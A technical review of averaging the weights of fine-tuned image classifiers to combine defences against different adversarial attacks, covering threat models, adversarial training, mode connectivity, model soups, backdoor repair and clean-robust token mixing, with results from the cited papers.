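# Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models to combine defences against different attacks

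## Threat models, robust accuracy and weight averaging

Checkpoint mixing is a method of building one neural network out of several. A developer trains copies of the same architecture for different purposes, saves each copy's weights as a checkpoint, and adds the checkpoints together in chosen proportions. The resulting network is no larger or slower than each copy. Most of the literature calls the method model soups, model merging or weight interpolation. Researchers have tried it as a defence because a suitable mix of two copies that have learned to resist different attacks may resist both.

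Image classifiers often give wrong answers after changes to a picture that no person would notice. Adversarial training shows the network such altered pictures while it learns, but it protects mostly against the kind of change used in training. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network, a ResNet-18 trained against one kind of change (ℓ∞, defined below), classified 83.7% of unmodified test images correctly and 48.1% under the attack it had trained on. Under another kind, ℓ1, it classified only 7.7% correctly. An attacker who can choose will use ℓ1, so the developer wants one network that resists both, preferably without losing accuracy on unmodified pictures.

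### What the attacker may do

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, write it as a set of permitted changes δ to an image x:

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and x + δ is still a valid image }

Here ε is the attacker's budget, and the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

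A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, and common budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, about 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every number, but each by only about 3% of its range. An ℓ1 attacker can change twelve numbers by their full range if it leaves the rest unchanged. Each of these attacks far exceeds the other's budget. The full ℓ∞ change has an ℓ1 norm of about 96, and changing twelve numbers by their full range gives an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget. A defence against one attack therefore has no obvious reason to work against the other. On ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues set the budgets at 4/255 for ℓ∞, 4 for ℓ2 and 255 for ℓ1. A threat model need not involve a norm; *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) also studies small rotations and shifts of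 the image.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack, and union accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every attack in a set. Suppose 60 of 100 images withstand an ℓ∞ attack and 55 withstand an ℓ1 attack. Union accuracy is 55% if every image that withstands the ℓ1 attack also withstands the ℓ∞ attack, and 15% if the 40 images that fail under the first attack and the 45 that fail under the second are all different. It must lie between these two values, so the average of the two robust accuracies, 57.5%, overestimates it.

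Tramèr and Boneh say the average shows the trade-off between robustness to different attacks most clearly, but for security they prefer the union, because a real attacker picks whichever attack works on each input. The union still omits attacks that could combine part of one change with part of another. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, combining two types of norm-bounded noise did not help the attacker, but combining noise with a rotation did more damage than either alone.

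### Adversarial training and its measurement

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ Δ(x)} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here, θ denotes the network's weights, x an image and y its correct label. The loss L grows as the network's output departs from the label. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to the image that increases the loss the most while the weights are fixed. E averages this maximum loss over the data, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that average. If Δ contains only the zero change, the formula reduces to ordinary training and yields a nominal model.

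Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random permitted change and computes how the loss responds to each colour value. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the permitted set, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached very similar losses, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Repeating these steps takes a lot of computation. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, put the computation for adversarial training at about ten times that for ordinary training.

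It also tends to lower clean accuracy, and the loss may be unavoidable. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a toy problem in which each input has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only weakly related to it. Together, the weak features predict the label more than 99% of the time, so a classifier built for accuracy relies on them. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift all of them slightly at once and reverse the prediction. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on this problem has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much data it trains on.

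Tramèr and Boneh studied nearly the same problem with two attackers, ℓ∞ and ℓ1. The ℓ1 attacker has enough budget to flip the one strong feature. A classifier that relies on the strong feature is fooled by the ℓ1 attacker, one that relies on the faint features is fooled by the ℓ∞ attacker, and no classifier does better than guessing on average over the two. If photographs were like this, no mixture of weights could help. Photographs seem to be easier to defend. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on real images, networks that trained on several attacks at once usually made 5 to 10% more errors than networks specialised in each, a real loss in accuracy but still far better than guessing.

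All such figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried. An image counts as robust when none of those attacks finds a harmful change, but one may still exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seemed to resist ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks because its gradients had become useless for guiding them. Attacks that need no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

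Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to catch such cases. It combines four attacks that need no tuning by the user, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses. A third, FAB, also has access to the network's internals, while the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the outputs and so does not depend on gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but two of more than 50 published models, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore lists a best-known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure for each of its more than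 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Papers on mixing often use a lighter attack. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues run one of the self-adjusting PGD attacks for 40 steps, and Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, run plain PGD for 40, so robust accuracies from two papers can differ simply because the attacks differ.

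### Training one model on several attacks

Joint training is the direct way to make a network resist several attacks, because it includes all the threat models in one training run. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two forms. MAX runs every attack on each image and trains on whichever result has the highest loss. Averaging also runs every attack but trains on all the results, summing or averaging their losses. Madaan and colleagues added stochastic adversarial training (SAT), which runs one randomly chosen attack on each batch of images.

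MAX trains against an attacker who always finds the worst option in the union, whereas averaging and SAT train against one who picks an attack at random. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) makes this distinction explicit. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) objected that both older methods run each attack separately, and that training often leads to strong resistance to one attack and weak resistance to another. Their alternative, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds a single attack that tries a move in each norm at every step and keeps the most harmful one.

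Croce and Hein compared how much computation the methods need by using each one to train the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 from the start of this section for three more epochs (passes through the training data) against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks together.

| Further training | Clean accuracy (%) | Union accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ℓ∞ model) | 83.7 | 7.7 | 151 |
| SAT | 83.5 | 41.0 | 161 |
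| Averaging | 84.2 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 82.2 | 42.2 | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2 | 42.6 | 306 |

MAX and averaging take about three times as long as training on one attack, since they run three. The extra time brings very little benefit here, since SAT comes within two points of the best union accuracy with almost no extra training time. Maini and colleagues reported a wider gap in their CIFAR-10 experiments, 47.0% for MSD against 40.6% for the best of the simpler methods, so the ranking probably depends on training length and starting point.

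None of these methods lets the developer change the balance between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness after training. One could make SAT draw ℓ1 attacks more often, as Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues point out, but every new setting requires another adversarial training run.

### The mixing formula

Checkpoint mixing moves that choice to after training. Given two networks of the same architecture with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the mix is

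θ = w·θ₁ + (1 − w)·θ₂

for every weight in the network separately. If some connection has strength 0.8 in the first network and 0.2 in the second, then a mixing weight w of 0.25 gives it 0.35. For n networks the formula becomes θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ, with mixing weights that sum to 1. Ten balances now mean two training runs and ten sums, plus the cost of attacking each mix to find out how good it is.

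Papers differ in which letter they use for the mixing weight and, more confusingly, in which model's share it measures. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues write w. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses α for the share of the fine-tuned model, which is the second term in its formula. *Generalist* (2023) and its successor, *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), use γ, and a smaller γ gives more weight to the learner trained on clean images. Rebuffi and colleagues use β for the clean share, and they mix only adapters, small sets of parameters that have a clean and an adversarial version within an otherwise shared network. Their α balances the clean loss against the adversarial loss during training, so changing it requires retraining, while changing β only requires recomputing the weighted sum of the adapters.

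If all the mixing weights lie between 0 and 1, the mix is convex and lies on the line between two networks, or inside the triangle spanned by three. Weights outside this range are also possible and give an extrapolation. The formula θ₂ + w(θ₁ − θ₂) starts at the second network and moves a fraction w of the way to the first, so w = 1.2 goes past the first network and w = −0.2 moves in the opposite direction, away from it.

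Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) turned this into a method in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They subtract a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, call the difference a task vector, scale it by a factor λ, and add it to the original weights. A negative λ moves the model away from what it learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little harm to general language modelling.

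Adding two task vectors, each scaled by λ, to the original model is equivalent to taking a weighted average of three models, in which each fine-tuned model has coefficient λ and the original has 1 − 2λ, which is negative when λ exceeds one half. The sum works best when the vectors are nearly orthogonal. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that even then their effects may not simply add, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights.

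For the same reason, averaging weights differs from the older practice of averaging outputs. An output ensemble runs each of its k networks on the input and averages their outputs, which takes k forward passes, while a weight average takes one. Wortsman and colleagues note that the two methods give the same result when the networks differ only in a final linear layer, but they generally give different results otherwise. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in succession triples the input whether the weights are 1 and 3 or 3 and 1. Averaging the outputs of these two networks also triples the input, but averaging their weights gives 2 and 2, which quadruples it.

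Averaging weights can be nearly as accurate as an output ensemble and takes less compute to run. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on ImageNet with different settings. The plain average of the weights reached 79.97% accuracy, against 81.19% for the output ensemble. On five test sets of unusual images, the weight average did better, with 51.45% against 50.77%.

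These are clean images and natural variations, with no attacker involved. Under attack, an output ensemble has no guaranteed robustness that could serve as a benchmark. Tramèr and Boneh point out that two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may together be robust to neither. Weight averaging can also fail for a separate reason, because averaging all the layers of two networks that share no training typically produces a network no more accurate than one with random weights.

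## When two trained networks can be averaged: findings of 2018 to 2022

Averaging can fail even when two networks compute exactly the same function. A network with two hidden units is enough to show this:

f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x)

Relu leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The first hidden unit multiplies the input by 1, the second multiplies it by −1, and both apply relu to the result. The output is the first unit's value minus the second's. An input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3 and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3, so the network returns its input. Swapping the two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the network's output.

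| Network | Weights into the hidden units | Weights out of the hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | x |
| Units swapped | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | x |
| Average | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs 0 for every input. Unequal mixing weights do a little better, because a mix that gives one network weight w and the other 1 − w computes (2w − 1)²·x. With w = 0.75, it returns a quarter of the input.

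Training does not favour any particular order of hidden units. Ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and real layers often have hundreds. Two networks that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different orders, so averaging them combines units that have unrelated functions.

One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Git Re-Basin did this for two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, and the error stayed nearly constant along the line between their weights. Matching more than two networks is harder. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the evidence showed only that each pair of networks has a suitable reordering, not that a single reordering of one network suits all the others at once. A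 developer who wants to mix three defences needs an order that works for all three. Most work on mixing avoids the problem by starting every network from the same checkpoint.

### Loss barriers and shared starting points

To find out whether averaging will work, researchers evaluate mixes at many points on the line between two networks A and B and look for a loss barrier, a rise in loss between the ends. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, define its height as the highest value on the line minus the average of the two ends. They use the error rate, but the definition works equally well with a loss L:

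barrier = max over w of L(w·A + (1 − w)·B) − ½·[L(A) + L(B)]

If the height is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected. The two tiny networks above are not, because with squared error as the loss and inputs whose average square is 1, both networks have a loss of 0 but the midpoint between them has a loss of 1.

The definition suits networks with similar losses. If A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.6, a loss that rises steadily from A to B still counts as a barrier of height 0.2. For networks with different strengths, such as two defences, it is safer to say there is a barrier only where the loss rises above that of both networks.

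Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network and trained them on the same data in different random orders. On ImageNet, when the copies separated at the very start of training, their average did no better than chance, even though both had begun with the same random weights. When the copies shared the first part of their training and separated later, averaging them did not reduce accuracy. Neyshabur and colleagues (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that two networks fine-tuned separately from the same pre-trained weights also generally had no barrier between them, meaning that loss did not rise along the straight line between their weights. Their explanation is that pre-training leads both runs into one flat basin, a wide region of low loss, and that the straight line between two points in such a basin stays inside it.

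The swapped units suggest that a shared start helps because early training probably settles which unit does which job, and copies that separate later inherit that arrangement. Fine-tuning then moves the weights only a little, so a given unit still does much the same job in both copies. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and a shared start does not guarantee that two models can be averaged. In their work on model soups, Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between CLIP models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, mainly when they had used a high learning rate, which makes each weight update larger.

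### A quadratic approximation

If the two networks do lie in one basin, a short calculation gives an estimate of the mix's loss. Let d = A − B be the difference of the weights, so that the mix is B + w·d, and let g(w) be the loss at that point. Suppose that g is a parabola. Then

g(w) = g(0) + g′(0)·w + ½·w²·dᵀHd

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and dᵀHd measures how sharply the loss bends upwards along the line. Setting w = 1 gives the unknown slope, g′(0) = g(1) − g(0) − ½·dᵀHd. Since g(1) is L(A) and g(0) is L(B), substituting the slope back yields

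L(mix) = w·L(A) + (1 − w)·L(B) − ½·w(1 − w)·dᵀHd

The first two terms are the weighted average of the two losses. The third lowers the loss of the mix when the loss curves upwards. This reduction is largest at w = ½, where it equals ⅛·dᵀHd. If both networks have a loss of 0.50 and dᵀHd is 0.8, the equal mix has a loss of 0.40.

With positive curvature, the mix always has a lower loss than the weighted average of the two networks' losses. It can have a lower loss than the better network only if their losses differ by less than ½·dᵀHd. With losses of 0.2 and 0.9 and the same curvature of 0.8, the equal mix has a loss of 0.45, and no mix on the line between the two networks has a loss below 0.2.

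A developer combining defences has to apply the formula once for the clean loss and once for each attack, and each loss has its own H. Each specialised network has a high loss under the other's attack, so the mix would be mediocre against both if its loss were only the weighted average. How well it performs therefore depends heavily on the size of the bonus.

Doubling the distance between the networks quadruples the bonus, because d appears in it twice, as long as H stays roughly constant along the line. H does not stay constant over long distances. For the two tiny networks, the loss along the line is 16w²(1 − w)², and its curvature at either end is 32. With that curvature, the formula predicts a loss of −4 at the midpoint, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss there is 1, because the line crosses a hill between two valleys, and the hill can't be detected from the curvature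 at the ends.

With an adversarial loss, the most harmful change to an image may differ from one point on the line to the next. If the loss is convex along the line for every fixed change, the worst-case loss is convex too, and the mixed network's loss is still no higher than the weighted average of the two networks' losses. However, the worst-case loss may have kinks, which a parabola cannot reproduce.

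Wortsman and colleagues derived a related formula that estimates the difference in loss between a weight average and an output ensemble. Upward curvature in the loss favours the weight average, while disagreement between the two networks' outputs favours the ensemble, especially where the averaged network has low confidence. The estimates correlated strongly with the measured differences once the researchers excluded models fine-tuned at the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴. Those models had moved far from the starting checkpoint, where the approximation should be least reliable.

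### From one training run to many

*Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) covers the easiest case, averaging checkpoints from a single run. Its method, stochastic weight averaging, usually begins with ordinary training for about three quarters of the normal number of epochs. It then keeps the learning rate constant or lowers it repeatedly in cycles, rather than reducing it towards zero as ordinary training would, so that the weights keep moving. It saves a checkpoint after each epoch or cycle and averages the weights of all the checkpoints equally.

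Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages collected from the training data. The averaged network's signals differ from those of the checkpoints it was made from, so it needs one more pass through the data to recompute these averages.

With ordinary training, a 164-layer ResNet reached 78.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Weight averaging raised this to 79.8% in the same number of epochs and to 80.4% with 50% more epochs. On ImageNet, ten further epochs with averaging raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%.

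In a more extreme test, Izmailov and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for all 300 epochs. Individual checkpoints reached only about 65%, but the average of those from epoch 140 onwards reached 81.7%. They attribute this to the checkpoints circling the edge of a region of good weights, so that their average falls near its centre. This agrees with the quadratic formula, in which checkpoints on opposite sides of a basin gain most from averaging.

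In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman and colleagues averaged two networks trained on different data. CLIP learns from captioned images from the web, and it can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", which is called zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP better at ImageNet but worse at unusual images of the same objects, such as sketches and sculptures. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, mixes the weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the results for a large CLIP model when the two sets of weights are mixed equally.

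| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Average accuracy on five sets of unusual images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Equal mix | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged network did better than both of the networks it combined on both measures. At every mixing weight, and on each of the six test sets, its accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two networks' accuracies. That average is a fair baseline because anyone could reach it by picking one of the two networks at random for each image, with the same weights. Wortsman and colleagues recommend weighting the networks equally when nothing is known about the images the model will be used on. Their study covered only natural variation, not adversarial changes, so "robust" in the title does not mean resistant to an attacker.

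*Model soups* (2022) extended averaging to many networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint. The plain average of its 72 fine-tuned CLIP models was slightly less accurate on ImageNet than the best single model, which reached 80.38%. A greedy soup avoids this by ranking the models by accuracy on held-out images, starting with the best, and adding each of the others in turn only if the average's accuracy on those images does not fall. The greedy soup kept five models and reached 81.03%.

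For a much larger model, ViT-G, the method kept 14 of 58 fine-tuned models and reached 90.94% accuracy, against 90.72% for the single model that did best on the held-out images. The gains were modest but needed no further training. Averaging two models tended to help more when fine-tuning had moved them in less similar directions from the shared checkpoint.

### Adding a missing skill, and misleading text

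*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, a method for repairing a model's specific weaknesses. PAINT fine-tunes CLIP on a task it does badly, then mixes the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. It chooses the proportions using held-out images from the new task and from ImageNet. On nine tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite images, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one.

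One of the weaknesses was to typographic attacks, in which a note with the word "dog" on it can make CLIP mistake a cat for a dog. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on photographs of scenes to which a program had added wrong class names, then mixed its weights with those of the original model. They tested the mixed model on 110 photographs they had taken of real objects with notes on them. Accuracy rose by 41 points, or about 45 photographs, even though none of the objects' classes had appeared in the fine-tuning data. ImageNet accuracy again fell by less than one point.

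The test set is small, and nobody searched for the words or positions most likely to fool the patched model, so this is weaker evidence than robust accuracy under a PGD attack. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) later compared PAINT with its own defence, which places a learned token before each class name so that CLIP ignores misleading words. Over ten datasets with misleading text added, PAINT averaged 49.9% accuracy and Defense-Prefix 44.2%. On the original images, Defense-Prefix was slightly ahead, at 60.9% against 59.6%. The added text therefore still lowered PAINT's accuracy by about ten points. PAINT also requires access to the weights, as *QuISE* (2026) notes, so customers of a closed model cannot apply it themselves.

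Ilharco and colleagues also patched all nine tasks into one model using three methods, including joint and sequential patching. Joint patching fine-tunes once on the data from all the tasks. For the largest model, it came within 0.5 points of using a separate specialised model for each task. Sequential patching adds one task at a time and mixes the weights after each step. For a smaller model, it raised average accuracy over new and old tasks by 11 points, whereas fine-tuning in sequence without mixing lowered it by 4.6.

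Parallel patching fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each task and averages the copies with the original. It did worst of the three methods, though it still improved on the unpatched model. This is discouraging for mixing defences, which also combines separately trained models. The result may be partly due to crude mixing weights, since all nine copies received the same share. An automatic search for better shares added less than half a point on average, but an exhaustive search over smaller groups of tasks usually found better ones.

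### Curved paths, backdoor repair and the robustness barrier

None of these experiments used adversarially trained networks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, had already done so, with pairs of networks that had trained independently. Since a straight line between such networks usually crosses a barrier, they joined each pair with a curve:

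φ(t) = (1 − t)²·A + 2t(1 − t)·C + t²·B

The curve starts at A when t = 0 and ends at B when t = 1. A third set of weights, C, determines how the curve bends. To find C, the training procedure repeatedly picks a random t, computes the loss of the network at that point, and adjusts C to lower the loss. The coefficients of A, B and C always sum to 1, so every point on the curve is a weighted average of the three. At t = 0.1, the shares are 81% A, 18% C and 1% B.

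Zhao and colleagues first used the curves to repair backdoored models. A backdoor makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the image and behave normally otherwise. As the trigger, they added a small white block to the lower right corner of 10% of the training images, and they relabelled those images as a single target class. Two networks trained on this data gave the target class for at least 98% of images with the trigger. The defender has both networks and between 50 and 2,500 clean images, and trains a curve between the networks using only the clean images. The table compares one point on each curve with ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers, and VGG is an older type of image network.

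| Dataset and network | Clean images | Curve: clean accuracy (%) | Curve: attack success (%) | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy (%) | Fine-tuning: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 | 1.1 | 84 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | 77 | 3.3 | 74 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 50 | 63 | 2.5 | 46 | 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96 | 2.5 | 96 | 14 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 | 4.3 | 89 | 63 |
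| SVHN, ResNet | 50 | 82 | 16 | 76 | 60 |

On CIFAR-10 with VGG, fine-tuning and the curve both nearly eliminated the backdoor, and the curve kept more clean accuracy. On SVHN, the curve removed far more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 clean images, fine-tuning kept higher clean accuracy (83% against the curve's 77%) but left a higher attack success rate (20% against 2.3%). Adding random noise to the weights ruined clean accuracy and often left the backdoor working, so moving the weights is not enough on its own to explain the repair.

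A defender with only one suspect model can fine-tune a copy on clean data and join the two with a curve. The method also removed errors that an attacker had introduced by editing the weights directly. When CIFAR-10 networks had been edited to misclassify four chosen images, training the curve on just 50 clean images corrected all four while keeping 88% accuracy on clean data.

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence, backdoors an entire curve and releases only its two ends. A new curve trained on 2,500 clean images still cut the attack success rate to 3.8% with 90% clean accuracy, but fine-tuning did almost as well, with 4.1% and 88%. Choosing the point on the curve is harder in practice, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest accepting a drop of about 6 points in clean accuracy,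 but they took that figure from the same experiments, so it may not carry over to other models.

For attacks on the input, they trained three curves on the full CIFAR-10 training set: one between two regular networks, one between a regular and an adversarially trained network, and one between two adversarially trained networks. They then attacked nine evenly spaced networks on each curve with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The clean loss showed no barrier on any curve. The loss under attack rose between the ends of all three, most clearly when at least one end was adversarially trained. Networks on the curve between two adversarially trained networks were less robust than either end.

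The loss under attack rose and fell with the curvature of the loss with respect to the pixels. This curvature is different from H, which concerns the weights. Where the loss curves sharply as the image changes, a small perturbation can raise the loss a lot.

The robustness barrier and the backdoor repair may have the same cause. Training the curve on clean images preserves clean accuracy along it but not backdoors or robustness, and both disappeared. When Zhao and colleagues trained the curves adversarially instead, the barrier between two robust networks vanished, but the barrier between a regular and a robust network remained. Rebuffi and colleagues later found that a straight-line mix of a clean and a robust transformer also failed, and those networks had also been trained independently.

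These failures all involve networks that did not share a checkpoint. The successes with a shared checkpoint involve ordinary training, where the copies differed in their data or settings but none had to withstand an attacker who adapts to the network. When one copy is trained against ℓ∞ attacks and another against ℓ1 attacks, each minimises a different loss and may reach weights at which the other's loss is high. In 2022 it was still unclear whether two networks fine-tuned in this way from one checkpoint would stay close enough for their average to resist both attacks.

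## Mixing a clean model with a robust one: 2022 to 2026

The simplest pair to mix is a normally trained model and an adversarially trained one. A mix that kept the first model's clean accuracy and the second's robust accuracy would remove one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training.

### The size of the accuracy gap

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without saying how well a nominal model does on the same images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, worked out the difference for 186 models from the RobustBench leaderboard:

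gap = clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of a nominal reference

A robust model with 84% clean accuracy has a gap of −10 points if the reference reaches 94%. The gap depends heavily on the reference, so Bunzel uses several, including the best and the median nominal model on public leaderboards, the best nominal model available when the robust model came out, and a nominal network with the same architecture as the robust one. The matched architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training. The table gives averages over all the robust models in each group.

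| Threat model | Robust models | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Gap to best nominal model | Gap to median nominal model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

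On average, robust models score lower than every reference in all four groups. A few outperform their matched nominal network, by at most 0.4 points.

The matching is rough because, for about half of the robust models, Bunzel found no published nominal accuracy for the exact architecture and used a similar one. With exact matches only, the average gaps are 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points, in the order of the table. The ImageNet references also come from an older training recipe, and a newer one would probably widen the gap. The list stops in 2024. Until then, the average clean accuracy of the robust ImageNet models was rising quickly, from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

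*MixedNUTS* (2024) combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one by mixing their outputs after a nonlinear transformation. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, it came closer than any other robust model to the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model, falling 4.3 points short. The method needs no additional training, and the user can change the balance between the two classifiers while the system is running. Like any output ensemble, however, it has to run both networks.

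### One network with two classification tokens

Rebuffi and colleagues built clean and robust versions of one network that differ in very few weights. The network, ViT-B16, is a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. It cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of 768 numbers called a token, and lets the tokens influence one another through a series of layers. It also has a classification token, whose 768 starting values are set in training and are the same for every image. In their ViT-B16, the final classifier uses the average of the image tokens, so the classification token can affect the answer only through its influence on them.

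The clean and robust versions each have their own classification token and share everything else. During training, the network classifies unmodified images with the clean token and attacked images with the adversarial token, and it minimises

α·L(x, clean token) + (1 − α)·max L(x + δ, adversarial token)

The maximum is over ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. At test time, the network runs in clean mode or robust mode, depending on the token it receives. The table gives results on ImageNet with α = 0.5. Robust accuracy is accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

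| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images only | 82.64 | 0 |
| Attacked images only | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| Both, all weights shared | 82.37 | 0 |
| Both, two tokens, clean mode | 83.56 | 0.01 |
| Both, two tokens, robust mode | 77.69 | 49.87 |

When the two versions shared all their weights, training produced no robustness, even though attacked images accounted for half of the loss. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which the short attack used in training (two steps of PGD) stops fooling the network while a longer one still succeeds. Adding a second classification token, which has 768 parameters, prevented it. Separate patch-embedding layers, position codes or normalisation settings worked about as well but needed 49 to 770 times as many extra parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theoretical explanation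 for why such a small change has such a large effect.

Clean mode was also 0.9 points more accurate than the nominal network, so training on attacked images seems to have improved the shared weights for ordinary classification. Robust mode, however, was 6.3 points less robust than the network trained only on attacked images.

Users of this network have to choose a token before knowing whether someone has tampered with the image. Mixing the tokens removes that choice because one model then handles every image. Rebuffi and colleagues took a network trained with α = 0.4, which did better in both modes than the one in the table, and replaced its two tokens with β times the clean token plus (1 − β) times the adversarial one. They also mixed all the weights of the nominal and adversarially trained ViT-B16 networks, which had been trained independently. In the table below, β is the share of the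 clean token or of the nominal network.

| β | Mixed tokens: clean accuracy (%) | Independent networks: clean accuracy (%) | Independent networks: robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.25 | 76.88 | 56.19 |
| 0.1 | 78.63 | 28.72 | 8.56 |
| 0.2 | 79.14 | 1.38 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 79.74 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.49 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 83.05 | 1.72 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 83.54 | 43.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 83.69 | 78.56 | 0.01 |
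| 1 | 83.76 | 82.64 | 0.00 |

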